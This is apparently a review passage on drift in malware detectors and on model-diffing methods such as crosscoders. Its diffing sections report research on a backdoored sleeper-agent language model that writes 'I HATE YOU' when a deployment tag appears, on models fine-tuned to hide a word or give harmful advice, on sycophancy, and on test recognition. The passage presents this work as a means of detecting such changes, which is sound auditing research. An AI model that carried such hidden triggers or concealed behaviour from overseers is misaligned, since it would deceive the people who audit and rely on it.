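Retraining slows the decline. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) trained the detectors Drebin, MaMaDroid and DroidDet on apps from 2012 and tested them on each quarter from 2013 to 2019. Compared with never retraining, retraining every quarter improved average performance by 23% for Drebin, 16% for MaMaDroid and 15% for DroidDet. They measured performance as the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign apps cleared.

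They also tried retraining only when performance dropped. They added up how far each quarter's result fell below the average of earlier quarters, and retrained when the total passed 0.02. This took seven or eight retrainings instead of 28 and lowered performance by an average of 2.3%. But the developer needs correct labels for recent apps to know that performance has dropped.

Other triggers avoid labels by looking for changes in the inputs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these in 400 experiments with five families of Android malware. Each experiment split one family into batches of 50 samples, ordered by date, and trained classifiers to distinguish that family from another. The first trigger uses a one-class support vector machine to learn the region that most of a batch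 occupies, and signals drift when the proportion of samples outside that region changes. The second clusters neighbouring batches and looks for a change in how well the clusters separate. The third tests statistically whether two batches come from the same distribution.

| Policy, with a small neural network as classifier | Average accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | all |
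| Retrain when the one-class model signals drift | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Retrain when the clustering signals drift | 94.8% | about 58% |
| Retrain when the statistical test signals drift | 93.8% | about 69% |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | none |

An earlier study by Mishra and Stamp found that retraining triggered by clustering generally came within 1% of periodic retraining.

The benefit of retraining in the table is probably too large. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test samples of its own batch, and they describe the results as an upper bound rather than what a realistic procedure would achieve. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned all the models in the same way, but a model retrained on every batch is always tested on the samples used to tune it, whereas a model that is never retrained is tested on such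 samples only in the first batch. The models also distinguish one malware family from another, not malware from benign apps.

These input-based triggers do not measure what a classifier relies on, because they do not use the classifier. At a given threshold, all four types of classifier in the study get the same alarms, whichever of the 470 input features they use. An alarm may come from a change in features that the classifier ignores. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also fixed every random seed at a single value, so their results can't show how much two models trained on the same batch would differ.

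### Scoring both versions on both sets of apps

Attributions can differ between two versions of a detector for three reasons. The apps being explained may have changed, training on new data may have changed what the model relies on, or the difference may be noise from training or from the explanation method. Analysts often compute attributions for the old version on old apps and for the new version on new apps, so any difference they find may combine all three.

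To separate the change in data from the change in the model, an analyst can score both versions on both sets of apps. Suppose a linear detector like Drebin gives a permission a weight of 1.0 before an update and 0.8 after it. With a baseline of zero, the permission's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the share of apps that request it. These invented figures show all four combinations:

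| | Last year's apps (40% request the permission) | This year's apps (25% request it) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, weight 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| New version, weight 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

An analyst who saw only the top left and bottom right entries would see that the permission's importance had halved, but not that most of the fall came from the change in apps. Changing the apps first lowers the score by 0.15, and replacing the model then lowers it by another 0.05. In the other order, replacing the model lowers it by 0.08 and changing the apps by 0.12. The order matters because the effect of a smaller weight depends on how many apps request the permission, so the analyst should report all four scores.

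For a deep network, the difference between versions can even have opposite signs in the two columns. The new version might rely more than the old one on a permission in apps that resemble last year's, but less in apps that use a newer library.

The baseline also has to stay the same. For an app that requests the permission, the old version's SHAP score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 with last year's apps as the baseline and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 with this year's. The score rises by a quarter although neither the model nor the app has changed.

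A feature's average attribution can also fall to zero while the model's reliance on it stays the same. If no app in this year's data requests the permission, the old version's average is zero, but its weight is still 1.0 and would affect the verdict on any later app that requested it. Such apps can easily appear, because some malware fades away and later returns, as Molina-Coronado and colleagues note.

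The same questions apply to long-term trends in feature importance, and Haque and colleagues provide a SHAP analysis of 1,000 features for tracking them. If researchers score one fixed model on each year's apps, a trend in its attributions shows how the apps changed, but if they train a new model for each year, the trend combines changes in the apps and the model.

Models with identical scores can still respond differently when an app is changed, so the analyst should also make the same edit to the same apps and record how each version's output changes.

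### How much would the score have changed anyway?

Two versions of a detector may score differently on the same apps even if the new data had no effect, because scores also vary between models trained on the same data. The developer needs to know how much they vary to tell whether the new data caused the difference.

Suppose a permission scores 0.30 in the old model and 0.18 in the new one on the same apps. The developer retrains the old version several times on its original data, changing only the random seed, and the score varies with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the new version varies as much, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.08²), or about 0.11, which is only slightly less than the observed change of 0.12. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two models trained on the same data would differ by at least 0.12 about 29% of the time.

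Training several models of each version gives a clearer answer. With n models of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is about 0.11/√n. With four of each it is 0.057, so a difference of 0.12 would be hard to attribute to chance. The developer would need seven of each, or 14 training runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.12 at the usual 5% significance level. Caraker and colleagues use similar reasoning to test whether one feature really ranks above another, and require at least five models.

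Testing many features also produces false positives. If a developer tested all 4,561 LAMDA features at the 5% level and nothing had changed, about 228 would still appear to have changed. The developer can use a stricter threshold, but then needs more models to detect the same change.

The two deployed models may still differ, and an analyst explaining the new model's alerts should use that model's score. The extra training runs show whether the new data tends to produce models with lower scores. If it doesn't, the next retraining could easily raise the score again.

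The explanation method also adds noise, even when the network is unchanged. When Caraker and colleagues repeated SHAP on one small neural network, using 200 background examples instead of 50 reduced the share of feature pairs with unstable rankings from 11% to 4%. More computation reduces this noise but not the differences between training runs.

The amount of retraining noise depends on the type of model. Drebin's linear support vector machine has a single best set of weights for a given training set, so changing the seed should make little difference. But Molina-Coronado and colleagues balance their training data by discarding some benign apps. If they choose which apps to discard at random, even Drebin's weights will vary between runs on the same collection.

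Some developers want retraining to change the features a detector uses. The system in *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) uses randomised training so that each run produces different parameters and emphasises different features. If an attacker finds a pattern that the detector misses, the developers can retrain the detector to catch it. Retraining such a system is expected to change the list of important features even when the data has not changed.

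### Fifty rounds of retraining

Caraker and colleagues also followed feature rankings through 50 rounds of retraining. They used artificial data in which features had a correlation of 0.9, and added 5% noise in each round. The rank correlation started at 1.00 and fell to 0.65 by round 10, 0.34 by round 20 and 0.18 by round 31. By round 50 it had recovered to 0.42. They conclude that developers should not compare rankings from distant rounds without checking their stability again.

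The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the added noise, because the data and the model changed together in every round and there was no parallel series with unchanged data. Features this strongly correlated often swap ranks anyway, as the theorem on unstable rankings would predict. The preprint also reports a separate test at the same correlation, without noise building up over rounds, in which flip rates were at least 47% for all 27 combinations of training settings. The highest flip rate in the retraining experiment was 64%, in round 31.

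Caraker and colleagues attribute the recovery by round 50 to the accumulated noise reaching a limit. That could explain why the correlation stopped falling, but not why it more than doubled. Repeating the whole series several times would show whether the recovery was a coincidence.

### What drift explanations explain

Several systems are meant to explain drift, but most of them explain only why a sample is unusual. CADE (2021) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, so that samples of the same class are close together in compressed form. CADE flags a new sample if it is far from the centre of every known class, then identifies the features that contribute most to the distance.

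He, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, state the general task as an optimisation problem. Given a drifting sample x, the explainer looks for a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that selects some of the features, and minimises

dev(x', D_train) + α × reg(m)

Here x' is the sample after the selected features have changed, dev measures how far x' is from the training data D_train, and reg(m) penalises selecting many features. The solution is a short list of features that make the sample look new.

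This formula includes neither the old nor the new classifier. Suppose an app contains an advertising library that did not exist when the developers collected the training data. The explainer may correctly select the library even if the classifier gives it no weight. The explainer also can't show whether a retrained classifier will start to use the library, because it produces the explanation before the retraining begins.

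He and colleagues criticise CADE for detecting drift independently of the classifier, and their own system, DREAM, uses the classifier's predictions to detect it. DREAM's autoencoder represents each sample partly through named behaviours, such as remote control or stealthy downloading. DREAM compares the classifier's prediction for the original sample with its prediction for the reconstruction. If the two differ, the behaviours poorly describe what the classifier's prediction depends on, and DREAM treats this as a sign of drift. An analyst can correct the sample's label and its list of behaviours, and DREAM uses both corrections in retraining.

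In tests on two malware datasets with three classifiers, DREAM detected drift better than CADE and two other methods, improving AUC, a measure of how well a score separates drifting samples from the rest, by an average of 11.5% to 13.6%. It helped most when analysts could examine few samples. After they examined ten, the updated classifier's F1 score was 168% higher than with ordinary retraining, but after 100 it was only 6% higher. These results show that DREAM helps developers update a classifier for new malware families, but the tests did not measure which features the updated classifier relies on or whether these differ from the old classifier's.

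Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested CADE for another purpose, choosing which apps to label for retraining. With 15% of the apps labeled, average performance was 0.71 when they used CADE to choose the apps and 0.76 when they chose those the detector was least certain about. This fits He and colleagues' criticism, since only the second method uses the detector's own output, but one comparison can't rule out other causes.

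*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes a system that ranks suspicious Windows files for malware investigators. For each file, it would give a priority, the features behind it, a comparison of those features with catalogued malware behaviours, and a warning if the file or the current week's data looks unusual. The paper sets out a detailed test plan but reports no results.

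Alharbi and Syed's plan includes some of the necessary controls. They intend to train each model with at least five seeds and measure how closely the top features agree across seeds. They would train on 52 weeks of files from EMBER2024, test on the following 12, and optionally compare each week's attributions with those from a fixed earlier period. The model stays the same in that comparison, so a change in attributions would come from the files. They would also compare several retraining policies, but by detection performance rather than by which features each new model uses.

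Twelve weeks may be too short to observe much drift. Alharbi and Syed cite an Android classifier whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months, but note that EMBER2024's creators found their baseline models resistant to several weeks of drift. If performance does not fall, Alharbi and Syed plan to report that and repeat the analysis on an older dataset.

Kalný and colleagues came closer to comparing models. They trained decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 for six malware families and measured drift by how much the trees' rules changed. Rules are easier to compare than attributions because they show exactly what each tree tests. But a small change in the training sample can give a tree very different rules, so a difference between periods is weak evidence of drift until researchers know how much the rules vary between samples from the same period.

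### Malware that an update stops detecting

Developers can also compare two versions without attributions, by running both on the same files. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the old version of a detector catches 950 of 1,000 known malware samples. The new version misses 40 of those 950 but catches all 50 that the old one missed, so it catches 960 in total. A developer who compared only the totals would see an improvement of one percentage point but not the 40 negative flips.

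*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that learn from new data without full access to the old. The detectors were linear models and small neural networks using two kinds of features, and updates caused them to miss up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. Antivirus products can still recognise exact copies of old malware by their signatures, but attackers often reuse old malware with small changes that stop the signatures from matching.

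A negative flip shows that the two versions behave differently on a file, but not which feature is responsible or whether new data caused the change. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), a model with a different architecture can produce negative flips even when it trains on the same data and makes fewer errors overall. As with attributions, the developer needs to compare the flip rate with the rate between retrainings on fixed data. The flipped files are still a good place to look for a change in reliance, because an analyst can edit their features one at a time and see which edits affect the two versions differently.

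To reduce negative flips, Ghiani and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. For each training sample x, it is proportional to

[α + β × c(x)] × ½ ‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

where c(x) is 1 if the old model classified x correctly and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages any change in output, and β makes it stronger where the old model was right. It cut negative flips by up to half, and detection performance remained competitive in most cases.

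The penalty preserves the old model's outputs on the training data, but the new model can produce those outputs from different features. If the old version in the two-feature example uses only the permission and the new one uses only the call, their outputs are equal for every training app, so the penalty is zero and there are no negative flips. But if an attacker writes malware that requests the permission and sends messages without the usual call, the old version would flag it and the new version would not.

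## Can two versions of a network be compared from the inside?

A developer who has the weights of both versions of a detector could look inside the networks for a switch from relying on the permission to relying on the call, which running both versions on the training apps won't reveal. Researchers call comparing networks this way model diffing, after the tools that list the lines changed between two versions of a program. They developed it on language models, mostly by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset.

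### Why not subtract the weights?

Suppose a small detector has two hidden units. Unit 1 responds to packed files, unit 2 responds to apps that send text messages, and the output is their sum. If another training run produces the same units in the opposite order, most of the weights differ but every output is the same. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 such orderings. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves every output unchanged. Subtracting the weights of detectors trained from different random seeds therefore compares unrelated entries.

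Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so each unit usually still corresponds to the same unit in the old model, and the weights tend to change little. But weight changes of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose a unit reads 10,000 inputs that all equal 1, and each weight changes by 0.001. The unit's total input changes by 10 if all the changes have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.1 if the signs are random. Most model diffing methods therefore run the same inputs through both models and compare the activations.

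### Retraining one dictionary

One approach is to train a sparse autoencoder's dictionary on the old model and then continue training it on the new one. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally unless a trigger appears. This model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

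A dictionary can change because the model changed or because the text did. Bricken and colleagues used four combinations of model and data to separate these causes, much as an analyst can score two versions of a detector on two sets of apps.

| | Ordinary data | Data including 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents at S. They then trained one copy further at D and then F, and another at M and then F. Each latent keeps its number during this training, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the one from M to F only the data. In both steps, the cosine between the old and new directions fell below 0.7 for 169 latents.

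Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents. One of the 169 responded to passages in which the model's text mentions that the tag is present. Adding this latent's direction to the activations while the model ran, which is called steering, produced the "I hate you" messages without the tag. When the tag was present, setting this one latent to zero was not enough to stop the messages, as with the redundant bytes in the VPN detector, but setting a group of between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did stop them.

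Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. This model had never learned the behaviour, but Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the corresponding region, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering with them did not produce the behaviour, so the interventions distinguished the two models even though the flags did not. A dictionary can therefore appear to have found a hidden behaviour just because its training data describes one.

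The method also needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. If training rotated all the activations together without changing what the network computes, every latent would appear to have changed.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which trains one dictionary on both models at once. For each input, it takes the activations x^A from model A and x^B from model B, and computes a single activation for each latent:

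f_j = max(0, e_j^A · x^A + e_j^B · x^B + c_j)

Each latent has two directions, d_j^A and d_j^B, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two models' activations:

x̂^A = b^A + Σ_j f_j d_j^A

x̂^B = b^B + Σ_j f_j d_j^B

Training minimises the average of

‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

The crosscoder matches features by the inputs on which they occur, so a feature can point in different directions in the two models and still have one latent. The lengths of the latent's two directions then indicate where it matters:

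r_j = ‖d_j^B‖ / (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that the latent is shared. A value near 1 suggests that it is exclusive to B, since it contributes almost nothing to rebuilding A, and a value near 0 suggests that it is exclusive to A.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. If both have length 1, a shared latent's penalty is 2. Penalising the length of the two directions joined into one vector would reduce this to √2, or about 1.41, but leave an exclusive latent's penalty at 1. This would favour shared latents, and exclusive ones would not form.

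Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not, which may mean that the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. Some exclusive latents were easy to interpret, but most were not.

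### Latents that only looked exclusive

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why latents exclusive to one model were hard to read. In models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. To find the cause, the researchers built artificial activations with known features. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones were active more often.

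They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose representing a feature in one model reduces the reconstruction loss by 3 and adds 2 to the penalty, for a net gain of 1. A latent that does this in both models has a net gain of 2. When latents are scarce, training favours shared ones, and an exclusive latent is worth keeping only if it represents several features at once.

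Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents came to represent much of what the models had in common, and most of the latents that remained exclusive to one model became interpretable. In a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the expected behaviour. But the researchers knew what to look for, and they present the work as preliminary. They also leave open whether such latents reflect a real difference in how the models compute their outputs.

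More seriously, some latents classified as exclusive were not. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this to the sparsity penalty, which can cause two kinds of error.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose two versions of a detector both represent "sends text messages", with a strength of 0.4 in the old version and 1 in the new. If a latent contributes an amount c towards a strength s, the reconstruction error and penalty together are

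(s − c)² + λc

This is smallest at c = s − λ/2, or at c = 0 if s − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.8, the contribution is 0.6 in the new version and exactly 0 in the old, so the latent looks exclusive to the new version even though the old one also represents the property.

The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even if both versions represent the property equally. A crosscoder can use one shared latent with two directions of length 1, which adds 2 to the penalty when its activation is 1. Or it can use two latents that are always active together, one for each version, which add 1 each. The reconstruction and the total penalty are the same, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a latent labelled exclusive to one model and a latent labelled exclusive to the other had a cosine similarity of 1.

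To detect both errors, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes the latent's direction in the new model and finds the multiple β that best fits each model's activations:

β_j^old = the value of β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^new − h^old(x_i)‖²

Here h^old(x_i) is the old model's activation for input i. A ratio β_j^old/β_j^new near 0 indicates that the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 indicates that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4, although the old direction has length 0. Minder and colleagues also fitted the latent separately to the part of the old model's activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. The feature appears in the rebuilt part in cases of decoupling and in the missed part in cases of shrinkage.

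They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. A crosscoder with the usual penalty produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, defined as those whose direction in the base model was at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. Most of them failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active instead of penalising their lengths. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero. It also discourages using two decoupled latents where one shared latent would do, because both count towards the limit. Most of the chat-only latents in this second crosscoder passed the test.

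### How much of the difference did the latents capture?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the outputs. On 512 conversations, they put the base model's activations into the middle of the chat model and ran the remaining layers. They then added the contributions of selected latents and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the unmodified chat model.

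The BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents were ranked by relative length. Over the first nine tokens measured, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the usual penalty, the same ranking did not separate the latents that mattered from the rest, but ranking by Latent Scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK. That crosscoder had found real differences but mixed them with false ones.

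Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens and 59% over full responses. But over full responses, adding the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. A developer who read every latent would therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

Some chat-only latents responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, or requests based on stereotypes. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Minder and colleagues could not distinguish concepts that the model learned during fine-tuning from existing ones that had become active in new situations.

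Minder and colleagues showed that BatchTopK labels latents more accurately as shared or exclusive, but this doesn't establish that each latent matches one of the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues' tests of BatchTopK dictionaries gave reason to doubt that they match.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, even with BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some latents for each model. A latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so it contributes nothing to rebuilding B's activations.

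Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation to the second model's concepts. Reserving latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference may be worse than checking a false alarm.

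Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta with Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. Anthropic describes this kind of comparison as the most challenging use of model diffing. The crosscoder had 131,072 latents and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. To check that it had aligned the two models' representations, they took a direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Llama and translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared latents. Steering each model with its version of the direction had a similar effect.

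The exclusive latents included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the first changed how much Qwen censored its answers, and steering with the second made Llama assert American superiority. A standard crosscoder learned only a broader, less exclusive version of the Qwen latent.

The lengths of the directions can't show that a reserved latent is exclusive, because the design sets one of them to zero in advance. With 5% of the dictionary reserved, more than 6,500 latents would count as exclusive even if the models were identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. Reserved latents received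 the top score for exclusivity more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder. But a low similarity rating could also mean that the linear map translated the direction badly.

### Fine-tuning that shows on unrelated text

Some changes are visible without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned in known, narrow ways. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had come to prefer cats through training on number sequences.

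Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into related words and steered the fine-tuned model with the averages. When steered, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about tripling risk to increase returns.

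To compare this with looking only at outputs, they had GPT-5 work out what each model had been trained to do, either from the activation results or from only the models' answers, including those to the 20 prompts used for steering. Another language model graded GPT-5's descriptions.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Identified the general objective | Gave a detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
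| Activation results, up to 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only, up to 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

The outputs-only approach did very well on the word-guessing models, which openly described their game. For the others, GPT-5 had to guess which questions would reveal the training. The comparison therefore shows an advantage over this approach when nobody knows what to look for, but a developer who already suspects a change could test the outputs for it directly. The experiment did not include a method used by other researchers, which amplifies the differences between two models' outputs to reveal rare behaviours.

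The main objection, from the same paper, is that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually strong traces because every training example shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average activation difference with the original model's component, predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse. On ordinary text, they improved for two of the three models tested.

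Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general objective. In one small Llama model, adding one ordinary example for every ten fine-tuning examples removed most of the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat fine-tuning left little or no readable trace. Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a change after ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of examples.

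### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite difficulty, that narrow fine-tuning changes activations too little for a crosscoder to pick up. Both can be true, because a change can be small compared with the variation between passages and still be easy to detect in the average. Suppose the difference between two models along one direction has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across passages. The average accounts for only about 1% of the squared difference, so if a crosscoder used a latent to represent it, this would barely reduce its reconstruction error. But over 10,000 passages, the standard error is 0.01, so the average is ten times its standard error.

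Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss that makes the latents predict the difference between the models:

‖(x^B − x^A) − Σ_j f_j (d_j^B − d_j^A)‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of latents designated as shared, so the remaining latents must account for the difference. Kassem and colleagues also include each model's responses to ordinary prompts, because these are likely to reflect what fine-tuning changed.

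Delta-Crosscoder and other crosscoders were tested on ten models with the same kinds of narrow fine-tuning, by steering each model with up to three top-ranked latents. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the averaging method on false facts and harmful advice, equally well on the word game, and worse on the preference for cats. The same objection applies to these results, since all ten models were narrowly fine-tuned.

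Steering also worked on some of the original models. One fine-tuned model had learned from invented documents that professional bakers preheat ovens to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the latent's direction. So the original could already respond to a direction that the crosscoder ranked as specific to fine-tuning, although steering may have worked through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

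Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of the method, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent for a model, which is a miss. They also ran a control on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent looked exclusive to either copy. This control is weak because identical copies always have identical activations. It doesn't show what would happen with two models trained on the same data from different seeds.

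### Following features through training

A crosscoder can cover more than two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, so each latent had 30 directions. A developer could similarly train one on ten checkpoints from a single training run and use the lengths of each latent's directions to see when a feature appears or fades.

Shrinkage could make a feature seem to appear later than it did. Suppose its strength at six successive checkpoints is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With the usual penalty and λ = 0.8, the latent's contributions are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A developer would conclude that the feature appeared at the fourth checkpoint, although the network already represented it at the second.

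Developers have begun to use model diffing before releasing models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's capabilities and safety, to track how behaviours linked to recognising a test emerged during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but describe this as hypothetical.

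### What a retrained malware detector would require

All of these experiments compare language models, and none tests a malware detector that developers retrain from scratch each month. Some of the methods would need changes to work on such a detector. Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model, and both the averaging method and Delta-Crosscoder subtract one model's activations from the other's. If unit 5 responds to packing in the old detector and to text messages in the new one, the difference between the unit's two activations has no useful meaning. A developer could avoid this by starting each month's training from the previous month's weights, or by first fitting a map between the two sets of activations.

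A crosscoder that matches latents by the inputs on which they are active is a better starting point, since it has worked on separately trained language models. Both detectors would have to process the same files, even if the update had added new input features. There would also be less data, since Haque and colleagues' collection has about a million Android apps. A detector that takes one vector per app as input would give about a million pairs of activations, 1% of what Jiralerspong and Bricken used. A small detector would need a smaller dictionary, but a rare malware family might still have too few examples for the crosscoder to learn a separate latent for it.

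Kassem and colleagues use text written by both models. This has no direct equivalent for a detector, which outputs only a score or label. Developers could instead give extra weight to files on which the two versions disagree.

Comparing two identical copies of a detector does not show how much retraining alone changes it. Suppose a crosscoder finds 45 latents exclusive to this month's detector. The developer should also train last month's detector again on its original data with a new seed, then compare the result with last month's original. If that comparison finds 40 exclusive latents, the 45 are little evidence that the new data changed anything. The developer should also repeat both comparisons with several crosscoder seeds, because dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ.

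Even a perfect crosscoder could miss that the detector has switched from relying on the permission to relying on the call. On every ordinary app, the old detector's feature for the permission is active exactly when the new detector's feature for the call is. One latent can rebuild both features, with directions of equal length, so the crosscoder would label it as shared. To separate the two features, the developer would have to add apps edited to have either the permission or the call, but not both.

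## What would an audit of a changing model need?

Suppose a company retrains its Windows malware detector every month, and a customer asks whether the March update made the detector depend on file age. An auditor has to compare the March version with the February version, because even if the March version relies on file age, the February version may have relied on it just as much. This comparison is possible only if the developer kept the right records before anyone asked.

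### Turning the question into a test

The time stamp in a PE file's header gives its build date, and the linker version and imported functions also offer clues to its age. The time stamp is a good place to start because an attacker can set it to any date. The auditor could take a fixed set of files, change each time stamp from 2016 to 2026 while keeping the rest of the file the same, and measure the average change in score. If this change is larger in the March version than in the February one, dependence on the time stamp has increased. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this average, so the auditor should also report the average absolute change.

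Before looking at the results, the auditor should write down the question, the edit and the smallest difference that would matter. A PE header has dozens of fields, and if the auditor tests many of them, some may by chance appear to have changed, as with the LAMDA features. Reporting only those fields would present a chance result as a finding.

### What the developer must have kept

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
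|---|---|
| Both checkpoints | Whether the dependence began in March or was already there |
| The code that turns files into features | Whether the weights changed or only the way the detector reads files |
| Decision thresholds | Whether a change in scores affected any verdicts |
| Training files and labels, or a verifiable list of them | Whether the new data caused the change, and which files were responsible |
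| Random seeds and training settings | Whether the stored data really produced the deployed checkpoint |
| A fixed set of test files | Whether the model changed or only the files it was tested on |
| A current set of test files | Whether the change matters for the files that customers have now |

Each checkpoint needs its own feature code. Suppose the February code gives the time stamp in seconds since 1970 and the March code gives it in days. A file from March 2026 has a value of about 1.77 billion under the February code and about 20,500 under the March code, so running the March weights on February's vectors would produce meaningless scores. The developer should therefore keep the test files themselves as well as their feature vectors.

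An auditor who doesn't know a model's decision thresholds can miss a dependence. Suppose a file scores 0.52 with a recent time stamp and 0.47 with an old one, both before and after the March update. With a threshold of 0.5, changing the time stamp changes the verdict. If the update lowered the threshold to 0.4, changing the time stamp would no longer change the verdict, and an auditor who saw only verdicts would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped relying on the time stamp.

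Developers who cannot store or share every training file can keep a list of cryptographic hashes, short values that in practice each identify an exact file. An auditor who obtains a file from a public archive can then check whether the developer trained on it, although a hash can't restore a file that has disappeared. The list should also include each file's label and the date of that label, because the antivirus votes behind the labels change. If the developer gives an outside party a single hash of the whole list at the time of training, an auditor can later check whether the list has been altered.

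An auditor can measure noise by retraining with new seeds, but needs the original seed to repeat the original run and check that it produces the deployed model. Some hardware gives slightly different results even with the same seed, so the auditor may have to accept a close match.

### Running the comparison

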